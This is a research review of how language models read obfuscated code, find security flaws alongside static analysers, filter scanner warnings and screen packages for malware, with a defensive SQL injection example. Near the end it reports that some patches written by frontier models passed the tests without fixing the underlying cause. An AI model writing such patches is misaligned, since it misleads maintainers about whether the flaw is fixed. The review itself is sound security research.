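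*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* put the same 100 items to seven models with at most eight billion parameters. Each model answered every item 25 times under 21 different prompts. The table shows how often the students and models were right:

| | Original | Neutral names | Misleading names | Altered control flow | Neutral names and altered control flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% | 31.1% |
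| R1-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B (reasoning) | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% | 16.8% | 19.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 12.4% | 13.2% | 9.6% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini (reasoning) | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |

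The students' averages combine different results for the two languages. In JavaScript, their accuracy fell from 43% on the original code to 16% on the version with both changes. In Python, it rose from 38% to 48%, and was highest, at 53%, with neutral names. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names led students to guess hastily. But each of these figures comes from only 47 to 67 answers, so the rise in Python could be due to chance. The drop in JavaScript is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

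The test probably understates the value of good names, because even in the original versions the researchers had replaced the function's own name with a neutral one. Function names were the kind that mattered most in Shen and colleagues' test of summaries.

Many students didn't follow the code step by step. For a function that computes a number series, only one of the 12 answers for the versions with original or misleading names was the correct 927. Most of the others were guesses, such as 12, 15 or a small number from a similar series. Students took about 140 seconds on average for original code and roughly a minute longer for obfuscated code. With misleading names, correct answers took longer than wrong ones, which suggests that students who slowed down were less likely to be misled.

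### Where people and models fail alike

The reasoning models tended to fail on the same items as the students. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the students' was 0.30 to 0.47 for the four reasoning models and 0.02 to 0.10 for the other three. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank the items in the same order, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. The true agreement may be higher, because each item had only about six student answers, which makes the ranking noisy.

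Both groups also had trouble with altered control flow. In Python, all seven models tended to do worse when the dispatcher had more states, although this relation was weak. More states didn't make the models' reasoning noticeably longer.

Misleading names lowered R1-Qwen-7B's score by 12 points, more than any other change did, but lowered the students' score by only two. Students with more than a year's experience in the language did better with misleading names than with the originals, at 56% compared with 40%. No model showed a comparable gain, but the 56% seems to come from only 27 answers, so it may be a chance result.

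R1-Qwen-7B and SmolLM3-3B did much better than the models without reasoning, probably because writing out the steps let them follow a flattened program without help from names or a familiar structure. The best evidence for this is that the same two models' accuracy collapsed when the prompt allowed only a very short answer.

Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3-0.6B averaged near zero despite their reasoning training. With the basic prompt, both got every item wrong. When the prompt asked for line-by-line simulation and included a worked example, Phi-4 Mini got 65% of the original functions right and Qwen3-0.6B got 25%. Their low averages therefore reflect how they handled most of the prompts more than their ability to follow code.

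### Confident mistakes

The same study's finding that misleading names lead to confident wrong answers holds only under certain conditions. The researchers tested nine models on another 50 functions and measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words it produced. They counted a wrong answer as confident if this probability was well above the model's average.

| Answers to functions with misleading names | Number of answers | Correct | Wrong and confident |
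|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly misleading names, little uncertainty at them | 202 | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| Most misleading names | 450 | 33.1% | 6.9% |
| Most uncertainty at the names | 450 | 36.0% | 8.4% |
| Both of the last two | 80 | 21.3% | 10.0% |

Accuracy fell sharply only when names were highly misleading and the models were uncertain at those names. The 10% in the last row is only eight answers, so the rise in confident mistakes is less certain than the fall in accuracy. There was also no general shift in confidence. When misleading names replaced neutral ones, the models' wrong answers became more confident on 24 functions and less confident on 26.

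The study warns that malware authors could exploit such mistakes, but the experiment used ordinary programming exercises and did not test this.

### Finding flaws in obfuscated files

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on a different task, which was to find security flaws. They used 565 files of up to 500 lines in Solidity (a language for blockchain contracts), C, C++ and Python. GPT-4o rewrote each file in 12 ways. A model succeeded if the flaws it reported included the right type.

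Obfuscation made the models miss some flaws they had found before, but it also led them to find others they had missed. The second and fifth columns below are calculated from the published results:

| Language | Flaws found before | Lost after obfuscation | Gained after obfuscation | Share of earlier finds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 18% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 48% |
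| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 44% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 58% |

The gains almost cancel the losses, so the average success rate fell by only one to three points. Relative to what the models had found before obfuscation, their results were most stable in Solidity and least stable in C, out of the four languages. Li and colleagues conclude instead that Solidity is the most sensitive to obfuscation and that C and C++ are more stable, but the models found far more flaws in Solidity to begin with, so they had more to lose.

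The results for C also suggest that many of the original finds were fragile. If a model's answers before and after obfuscation were unrelated, about 13% of the comparisons would be losses and 11% would be gains. The actual figures are about two thirds of those. Some answers might have changed after any edit, however trivial, so some losses and gains may not be due to the particular kind of obfuscation.

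The effect depended heavily on the class of change. These are the success rates of two of the stronger models:

| Version | DeepSeek-R1, C | DeepSeek-V3, C | DeepSeek-R1, Solidity | DeepSeek-V3, Solidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 17% | 78% | 83% |
| Neutral names | 24% | 15% | 75% | 77% |
| Comments removed | 35% | 22% | 79% | 88% |
| Encoded data | 23% | 15% | 77% | 80% |
| Opaque predicates | 26% | 17% | 76% | 80% |
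| Flattened control flow | 30% | 22% | 81% | 74% |
| Virtualisation | 5% | 1% | 74% | 80% |

Virtualisation almost eliminated correct answers in C but made little difference in Solidity, possibly because the C files were longer, averaging 256 lines compared with 35. Errors in the rewriting may also have contributed. Turning a long C file into a working virtualised program is difficult, and if GPT-4o accidentally removed the flaw, a model that no longer reported it would still be marked wrong.

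### Why obfuscation sometimes seems to help

Li and colleagues suggest that some changes remove misleading cues, which lets a model focus more on the flaw. Consistent with this explanation, removing comments improved DeepSeek-V3's results by three to five points in all four languages.

Some gains came from models raising more warnings, which could improve their scores because every file in the test contained a flaw. Neutral names raised the share of C files in which Qwen2.5-14B reported any flaw from 39% to 80%, and the share in which it named the right type from 8% to 17%. Its reports were therefore no more accurate, naming the right type about a fifth of the time with or without neutral names. On a set that included files without flaws, the same change might have produced many more false positives.

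### Are reasoning models more or less robust?

In the comparison with students, the best reasoning models did far better than the others on obfuscated code. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models in the Qwen and Llama families were more likely than their non-reasoning counterparts to lose a correct answer after obfuscation. One of these reasoning models, R1-Qwen-7B, appears in both studies. It did best in the comparison with students, but on the original Solidity files it scored 29%, the lowest of the 15 models. The choice of models therefore can't fully explain why the two studies disagree.

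Predicting what code will output is very different from searching it for flaws. A model can find the one right output by working carefully through the code step by step. When it searches for flaws, it is given no input, has a much longer file to read, and needs to know what counts as a flaw. A model can therefore follow individual steps well and still not know where to look.

The studies also measure robustness differently. The comparison with students mainly reports how many answers were right, while Li and colleagues count how many changed. A model with a high score has more correct answers to lose. In the student comparison, misleading names lowered R1-Qwen-7B's score by 12 points and CodeLlama's by only three, but these were similar shares of their original scores, 19% and 23%. Counting lost answers would make R1-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model, look less robust there too.

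Higher starting scores don't account for all of Li and colleagues' finding, though. They compared five pairs of Qwen and Llama models in four languages, and the reasoning model started with the higher score in only seven of the 20 cases. Some of the reasoning models may really be less stable at finding flaws. The reasoning versions were smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the result may not apply to larger reasoning models.

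A third study suggests that reasoning helps. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) asked models to turn obfuscated programs back into readable code, starting from pseudocode that a tool had reconstructed from the compiled program. At the heaviest level of obfuscation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9% for preserving the program's meaning, while ChatDEOB, a model trained specifically for this task, scored 58.3%. The score combines two similarity measures and is not based on running the restored code.

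Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and Codex with GPT-5-Codex, on 40 of the files. The agents generally found more flaws than the plain models, except in Python, where the DeepSeek models beat them on some files. The researchers had picked the files on which the plain models' answers changed most, which may partly explain why the agents seemed stable. Virtualisation still made the agents miss flaws in C and C++.

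### Whether to restore the code first

Wen and colleagues tested whether it helps to have a model make obfuscated code readable before using it. They gave seven models short functions in C++, Go, Java and JavaScript to translate into Python, then ran the translations. They used five kinds of obfuscation, which changed names or formatting, added code that never runs, or made learned changes designed to confuse language models. The last column gives the results when the same model restored the code before translating it.

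| Model | Plain code | Obfuscated code | Restored code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 57.1% | 48.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% | 56.5% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 16.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |

Restoring the code lowered the score of every model but one, although it fixed some failures. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote a faulty loop when it translated a binary search with meaningless names, but wrote the loop correctly after the names were restored. Restoration also introduced new errors, such as a loop in a Java function that stopped one item too early.

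For GPT-4.1, restoration repaired 69.8% of the cases that obfuscation had broken and broke 8.4% of those that had survived. If obfuscation breaks a share b of the cases, restoration helps only when

- 0.698 × b > 0.084 × (1 − b)

which means that b must be more than about 11%. Below that, the model has so many correct answers to spoil that even a small error rate outweighs the repairs. Wen and colleagues therefore suggest trying the obfuscated code directly, checking the result, and restoring the code only if the check fails. This requires a reliable check, such as a set of tests, which someone reviewing unfamiliar code may not have.

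The high scores in the middle column do not prove that the models understood the code. A model can translate a function line by line without knowing what it is for. It may also recognise a task and recall the solution, because the tasks come from HumanEval, a public set of exercises originally written in Python. Wen and colleagues did not test flattening or virtualisation.

A system that treats obfuscated code differently also has to recognise it. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested whether models could identify the style of renaming in Java methods obfuscated by three common tools, which all replaced the original names with short, generated ones. More surrounding code generally helped the models notice obfuscation, but it led one model, OLMo, to mislabel 10,303 methods as having random-looking names.

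### Steering a model's attention

*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) presents CodeSteer, a system meant to make models focus on the parts of a program that matter. When a language model produces a word, a mechanism called attention determines how much weight each earlier piece of text gets. CodeSteer changes these weights as the model writes its answer, without retraining the model.

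CodeSteer first uses the static analyser Joern to find the statements that depend on the input and those that can affect the output. It keeps the statements in both groups, along with the conditions that control them, and gives the corresponding pieces of text a relevance score p. It then adjusts the attention a that each piece receives:

- new attention = a × (p + ε)^β / the sum of the same product over all pieces

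The constant β sets how strong the steering is, and the small constant ε prevents any piece from dropping to zero. The whole program remains available to the model. CodeSteer changes only some of the later layers, and only about a quarter of the attention units (heads) in each.

Rong and colleagues tested four open models on Java versions of HumanEval and CRUXEval. The models had to classify claims about a program's output as true or false, so guessing would be right about half the time. Obfuscation lowered their accuracy on the first try by 6 to 12 points, and steering recovered between 28% and 107% of the loss. Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest, went from 94.6% on original HumanEval code to 85.3% on obfuscated code and back to 93.5% with steering. Prompting a model to focus on the same statements worked less well than steering in nearly every case and sometimes made the results worse.

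The results by class are for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 76.5% on the original HumanEval code and 83.1% on the original CRUXEval code:

| Change | HumanEval | HumanEval, steered | CRUXEval | CRUXEval, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 40.2% | 78.3% | 74.5% | 85.5% |
| Added unused code | 70.5% | 76.8% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| Indirect calls | 72.0% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 83.0% |
| Flattened control flow | 73.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% | 76.1% |

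Renaming accounts for almost three quarters of this model's average loss on HumanEval, and for a similar share of what steering recovered. But a model that didn't understand the code and guessed should score about 50%, well above this model's 40.2%, so it may often have favoured the wrong answer or failed to give a usable one. Steering may have corrected that behaviour as well as helping the model follow the program.

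In a smaller test, steering made no difference to accuracy on two other kinds of change. Accuracy stayed at about 67% when the researchers rewrote arithmetic in an equivalent form, and at about 71% when they reversed a condition and swapped its branches. In both cases the difficulty lies inside a single expression, and directing attention to the right line doesn't help a model that misreads that expression.

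Joern could analyse only 152 of 820 longer contest programs, which had 300 to 600 lines. On those 152, obfuscation lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 33.9% and steering raised it to 35.8%, a gain of about three programs. The method also needs access to a model's internal calculations, so outsiders can't apply it to models such as GPT or Claude. Rong and colleagues did not report steered results for the original code, so the gains may reflect a general improvement in reading code rather than a specific benefit for obfuscated programs.

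### Current agents on protected programs

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tested the strongest models of late 2026, which none of these experiments included. It used realistic compiled programs that were protected against analysis and absent from the models' training data. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the tasks, and those based on Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. Obfuscation only partly explains the low scores, because compilation had already removed much of the information in the source code.

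Tools that run the program do not remove the difficulty either. In *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) examined agents that only read compiled programs, agents that run them and agents that do both. They found that even the most advanced systems failed on complex tasks involving obfuscation, timing or unusual hardware.

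## Finding security flaws compared with static analysers

Most security reviews deal with readable source code. The reviewer looks for mistakes that let an outsider misuse the program, and static analysers built for this job (security scanners) have long searched for them with fixed rules. The two functions below look up a user by name in a database. The first has a common flaw and the second repairs it:

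```
def find_user(request, db):                    # flawed
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)

def find_user(request, db):                    # repaired
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,))
```

The flawed version inserts a website visitor's text directly into a command written in SQL, the language of many databases. If the text contains a quotation mark, the database may treat what follows as part of the command. This flaw, called SQL injection, can expose or destroy the data. The repaired version sends the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

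### How a scanner and a model read the two versions

A scanner's rule for this flaw lists sources, where outside input enters the program; sinks, where such input would be dangerous; and operations that make the input safe. Here `request.args` is a source, and the first argument of `db.execute` is a sink. The scanner marks `name` as untrusted and follows its data dependences. In the flawed version, `query` contains `name`, so the scanner marks `query` as untrusted too. Because `query` reaches the sink, the scanner reports the flaw and the path from source to sink. In the repaired version, `query` is fixed text and `name` reaches only the second argument, so the scanner reports nothing.

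A language model has no such lists. It may write out the same path or recognise a command assembled from pieces as a well-known mistake. It can also recognise a source that no rule covers, such as a project's own function for reading web forms. But it doesn't have to follow the path to the end, so it could flag the repaired version just because a visitor's input and a database command appear close together.

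A test made up only of flawed code can't detect this kind of mistake, because a tool that flags everything gets a perfect score. A stricter test uses pairs like the one above and gives credit only if the tool flags the flawed version and accepts the repaired one. A tool that flags everything then scores zero. If a tool flags code at random with probability p, it gets a pair right with probability

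- p × (1 − p)

which is never more than 25%. The two versions also share their purpose, their names and most of their text, so a tool can succeed only by noticing the difference that matters.

Scanners fail on some pairs too. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, give an example in which the scanner CodeQL raises a false alarm. Translated from Java, its central lines look like this:

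```
values = ["safe", name, "also safe"]
values.pop(0)              # removes "safe"
choice = values[1]         # "also safe"
```

The program then pastes `choice` into an SQL command, which is harmless because `choice` is always "also safe". If the program used `values[0]` instead, `choice` would be the visitor's text and the flaw would be real. CodeQL detects that untrusted text goes into the list and that an item comes out, but it does not work out which item. A model that follows the three lines can tell the two versions apart.

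### Three scanners and three models on the same projects

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) compared three scanners with three models on ten small C# projects containing 63 flaws. The flaws included SQL injection, passwords written into the code, weak encryption and outdated libraries. Each project had 3 to 10 files and at most about 5,300 characters, so a model could read all of it at once. The scanners ran with their default settings. The first three columns of figures are averages over the ten projects, and the last two are totals.

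| Tool or model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flaws found (of 63) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 56.7% | 18.7% | 0.260 | 13 | 2 |
| CodeQL | 62.5% | 28.4% | 0.386 | 21 | 5 |
| Snyk Code | 68.6% | 52.3% | 0.546 | 42 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.7% | 87.7% | 0.797 | 55 | 19 |
| Mistral Large | 78.3% | 78.3% | 0.753 | 48 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.3% | 84.7% | 0.750 | 52 | 18 |

The models found more of the flaws than any scanner did. Their average precision is also higher, because a project on which a scanner raises no warnings counts as zero precision. This happened to SonarQube on four projects. Over all ten projects together, 13 of SonarQube's 15 warnings were right, or 87%, compared with 74% to 79% for the models. Snyk Code, which uses machine learning, comes much closer to the models on the totals, with an F1 of 0.70 against 0.77 to 0.80.

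Some of the models' false alarms came from calling several libraries outdated when the projects used the latest versions, probably because those versions came out after the models were trained. A scanner with a regularly updated list avoids this mistake.

All three models named the right file for each flaw but always gave the wrong position within it. Gnieciak and Szandala ignored these errors when scoring, and suspect that models make them because they read text in chunks rather than lines and characters. A programmer could probably still find the flaw in a 40-line file, but would have a harder time in one of 4,000 lines. An agent whose tools display line numbers could copy them instead of counting.

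The scanners' low recall doesn't carry over to other tests. CodeQL found only a third of the flaws in the C# projects, but *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that it found 97% of those in the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them flawed. CodeQL also flagged 68% of the safe programs. Scanners find the kinds of flaw that their rules cover, and the OWASP programs probably match CodeQL's rules better than the C# projects do.

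### Letting a model filter a scanner's warnings

Scanners that miss few flaws tend to raise many false alarms, which people have to check. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied this at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where a check takes about 10 minutes and suspected false alarms get a second check. Of the 433 warnings in the study, 328 were false.

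Several research groups have therefore let a scanner search the code and a model judge each warning. Such a filter can't find anything that the scanner missed, so

- recall of the combination = scanner's recall × share of real flaws the filter keeps

If a scanner finds half of the flaws and the filter keeps 88% of those, the combination finds 44%.

The three studies give the model different kinds of help. Xiong and Zhang used agents that could search the project but not the web. ZeroFalse gives the model CodeQL's path from source to sink, the code along it, and a checklist for that type of flaw. The best system at Tencent, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to collect the conditions along a path, and an agent then judges whether any run could meet them. Du and some of the same colleagues had developed LLM4PFA earlier. The Tencent warnings concern null dereferences, divisions by zero, and reads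 or writes outside a list's bounds, which are bugs but not always security flaws.

| Study and code | Model | False alarms removed | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Zhang, OWASP Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4 | about 94% | 314 of 1,411 |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java projects | GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java projects | Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| Xiong and Zhang, recent C/C++ code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |
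| Du and colleagues, Tencent | GPT-4o | 98% of 328 | 25% of 105 |
| Du and colleagues, Tencent | Claude Opus 4 | 94% of 328 | 12% of 105 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Java projects | GPT-5 | 32 of 35 | 0 of 23 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Java projects | gpt-oss-20b | 33 of 35 | 5 of 23 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Java projects | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 35 | 0 of 23 |

The studies report these results under confusing names. For example, ZeroFalse's "recall" is the share of false alarms removed, not the share of real flaws found. Xiong and Zhang's summary gives 93.3% as the best result on Java projects. This is the 28 of 30 in the second row, where the filter also discarded two thirds of the real flaws.

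GPT-5 missed 12 of 18 real flaws in one study and none of 23 in another, although both used CodeQL warnings from real Java projects. The information in the prompt may explain part of the difference. When Iranmanesh and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the warning and the nearby code, its F1 score for recognising false alarms was 0.62. Adding the path and checklist raised that score to 0.96 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.62 to 0.37.

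The two studies also used different methods to decide which warnings were real. Xiong and Zhang matched two of their 50 warnings to known repairs, and one of them judged the rest by hand. Iranmanesh and colleagues compared all their warnings with the repairs for one published flaw per project, so a warning about a different, still unknown flaw would count as false. With only 23 real flaws, a filter that discards 12% of real flaws on average would have about a 5% chance of discarding none.

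On the OWASP programs, the losses depended heavily on the type of flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed only 1% of the SQL injections and 2% of the similar flaws that let a visitor run system commands, but it dismissed 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of those in weak hashing (an unsafe way of scrambling data such as passwords). These last two types, along with insecure cookies and the mixing of trusted with untrusted data, make up about 290 of the 314 losses. The model can trace an injection through the code, whereas the flaw in weak hashing is the choice of an old method, and Claude often treated warnings of that kind as advice on good practice. A company could let the model filter only warnings about injection and send the others straight to a person.

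Memorisation probably doesn't explain the OWASP results. When Xiong and Zhang gave the models only a program's name and asked whether it was flawed, the models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The C and C++ warnings in the fourth row came from code whose flaws were fixed months after Claude Sonnet 4's training ended. But some of those warnings were about things like unused variables, which a model can check with a text search.

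On the recent C and C++ code, Claude without tools removed 8 of the 22 false alarms. It still removed only 8 when the researchers gave it every file that the successful agent had opened. The agent did better because it looked for one fact at a time, for example by following a variable from its declaration to a use 64 lines later.

Searching more widely didn't help every model. DeepSeek Chat left 11% of the safe OWASP programs flagged when it answered directly and 13% as an agent in SWE-agent, one of the three agent programs in the test. In 145 cases, the agent overturned a correct dismissal. It had often switched from checking the warning to looking for other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much.

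At Tencent, simply asking a model about each warning worked poorly. GPT-4o dismissed 45% of the false alarms but also 34% of the real bugs. With LLM4PFA and Claude Opus 4, reviewers would have about 110 warnings to read instead of 433, but would miss about 13 of the 105 real bugs. Du and colleagues say companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, so they suggest using it to replace one of the two human checks rather than both. The warnings that every method got wrong came from functions that were about 96 lines longer than average and had 21 more conditions.

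### Whether repeated runs agree

A model may accept a warning in one run and dismiss it in the next. Du and colleagues therefore asked about each warning three times and used the majority verdict. If a model is right about a warning with probability p on each independent run, then

- chance that two runs agree = p² + (1 − p)²
- chance that the majority of three is right = 3p² − 2p³

If each of three runs is independently right 90% of the time, two runs agree 82% of the time and the majority is right 97% of the time. Like Sultan and colleagues' vote on termination, a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes consistently. The published results contain only the majority verdicts, so they don't show how often the three runs disagreed.

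Two runs can get similar overall scores and still disagree on many programs. Xiong and Zhang ran one agent twice on the same 50 safe programs, once without a web browser and once with one. It judged 43 programs correctly without the browser and 41 with it. Between two and 16 verdicts changed, depending on how many of the first run's seven mistakes the agent repeated. The browser could have caused some of these changes.

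The closest measurement of how much verdicts vary is the ten-answer vote on termination, which was undecided on 3% of programs for GPT-5 and 23% for Qwen3-32B. Security verdicts may vary more, because people also disagree about them. Two experienced programmers who labelled the recent C and C++ warnings for Xiong and Zhang initially agreed on 43 of 50. Some of a model's apparent errors may therefore be cases on which experts disagree.

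### What changed with the models of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic started giving selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on tests that mostly measure exploit writing, but its advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

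After the launch, the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Better models could explain the rise, but so could extra searching, since Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already examined. The lead developer of curl saw no sign that Mythos found more than the earlier tools had.

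Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Because Mythos is good at writing exploits, it can often test whether a flaw it suspects is real. Unlike a scanner's path from source to sink, a working exploit is the kind of evidence that the harness from He and colleagues grades as "witnessed".

One benchmark, CyberGym, applies this idea to flawed and repaired versions of the same program. A model must produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But the model receives a description of the flaw, so CyberGym mainly tests whether it can reproduce a known problem. The score also doesn't measure how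 often the model would wrongly report a flaw in repaired code.

### Thousands of reports and few fixes

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted the ledger's entries, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. As of November 2, 2026, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the developers responsible. Of the remaining entries, 1,654 were duplicates, 419 had been withdrawn by Anthropic, and 193 were waiting to be reported.

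The dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) summarises the same programme gives a higher number of fixes:

| | Garrity's count of the ledger | Anthropic's dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 4,866 | 4,458 |
| All reports | 5,083 | 5,087 |

The totals almost match, but the counts of reported flaws that have a fix differ. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) pointed out that the same gap existed in September, when the ledger marked 202 flaws as fixed and the dashboard 421. The ledger may be slower to record fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that neither source covers flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products.

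Even on Anthropic's figures, only 12% of the reported flaws have a fix, but this does not measure the models' precision, which is the share of reported flaws that actually exist. A real flaw stays unfixed until someone has read the report, reproduced the problem, written a repair and released it, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Developers may also agree that a bug is real but leave it alone because ordinary use never reaches that code. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between early September and early November, so developers had had little time to deal with most of them.

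Outside security firms that Anthropic pays to check findings provide a better measure of precision: they confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed, or 94.2%. VulnCheck doubts this figure because of the duplicates and withdrawals. A duplicate is still a real flaw, though reporting it again wastes a developer's time. If all 419 withdrawn findings were false and the firms had wrongly confirmed every one, the rate would fall to about 88%.

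However, the 94.2% covers only the findings that the firms reviewed. The models produced 37,966 findings in all, and the firms looked at serious ones first, so the rest may be less reliable. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to developers without an outside check, in some cases because the developers had asked for everything.

The developers of curl received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. They rejected 19 because they were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had not decided on nine. Precision could still be high on other projects, because it depends on how many flaws the code contains. Suppose a model flags 90% of flawed functions and 0.1% of sound ones. In a project with 200 flawed functions out of 10,000, it raises about 180 correct warnings and 10 false ones, for a precision of 95%. In a carefully checked project with only 10 flawed functions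 out of 10,000, it raises about 9 correct warnings and 10 false ones, for a precision of 47%.

None of these counts measures recall or compares the models with a static analyser run on the same code, so they can't show how much the models of 2026 have improved relative to static analysers since Gnieciak and Szandala's comparison.

Checking findings by hand limits how fast Anthropic can report them, and developers then need time to repair the code. Models can write repairs too, but these need careful checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The repairs rarely blocked every way of exploiting a flaw while leaving the program's other behaviour unchanged. Some passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause.

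## Screening software packages for malicious code

Malicious code does what its author intended, unlike a security flaw, which is a mistake the author would normally want to fix. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) defines malicious packages as those in which someone has deliberately embedded harmful functionality. A screener therefore has to judge the code's purpose as well as its behavior.

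The same operation can be legitimate in one package and malicious in another. A backup program reads a user's files and sends them to a server because the user installed it to do that, but a library that adds colour to text doesn't need to. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the gap between capability and intent in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*. Their example is a JavaScript function that runs system commands, which legitimate packages use to build software and malicious ones use to give an outsider control of the computer.

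Security analysts often decide whether a package is malicious by comparing its behaviour with its purpose. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, used a language model to extract 7,889 lines of reasoning from analysts' published reports. In 58% of them, the analyst argued that the behaviour contradicted the package's purpose. One package posed as a library for Amazon's storage service, but during installation it read an image file and ran text hidden inside it as code. Although a storage library may have to read images, it has no need to run code hidden in them.

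Scanners can also mistake careless code for malicious code. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) tested a scanner on 3,000 packages, and both of its false alarms were mistakes of this kind. One came from a harmless package that set its version number by running another file with `exec`, an outdated and risky practice.

Reassuring names and comments are weak evidence that a package is safe, because its author may want to mislead the screener. Even so, Guo, Liu and colleagues found that 80% of the malicious npm packages they collected did not try to evade detection. They attribute this to the lack of mandatory scanning before publication. Now that GitHub scans every version published on npm, that share may fall.

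### From published package to verdict

When someone installs an npm package, its installation scripts run automatically with that user's privileges. A screener therefore has to judge the package before installation, usually by reading the code.

IntelGuard, the system that Guo, Song and colleagues built, does this in four steps:

1. It finds sensitive operations, such as using the network, running commands, reading files or encrypting data.
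2. It traces the data and control dependences back from each operation to collect the code that determines what the operation does and when it runs. The static analysers PyCG and Jelly supply the call graphs.
3. A model describes what this excerpt does, and IntelGuard looks for similar malicious code in a collection drawn from analysts' reports. Similar code and similar behaviour count equally.
4. GPT-4.1 mini reads the excerpt alongside the closest matches and the analysts' reasoning, then judges whether it is malicious.

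IntelGuard flags a package if the model judges any excerpt malicious. One harmful function is enough to make a package dangerous, but this rule also multiplies false alarms. If the model wrongly flags each harmless excerpt with probability f, independently of the others, a harmless package with k excerpts gets flagged with probability

- 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f at 0.1% and 20 excerpts, that is about 2%.

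MalTotal (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *MALTOTAL*, 2026), designed for five programming languages, also extracts the code around sensitive operations. It starts from a list of 2,147 built-in functions and asks a model whether functions in outside libraries do similar things. A model then judges whether the excerpts are malicious without looking up known cases.

In CHASE, a supervising model plans the investigation of a package and gives tasks to two smaller models, one that decodes hidden code and one that fetches remote files and searches the web. In one case, the first smaller model decoded a command in an installation script and found a download address. The second found that seven security vendors had flagged that address. An analysis typically takes four and a half minutes, so Toda and Mori suggest using CHASE only on packages that faster scanners find suspicious. They also suggest that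 a person make the final decision.
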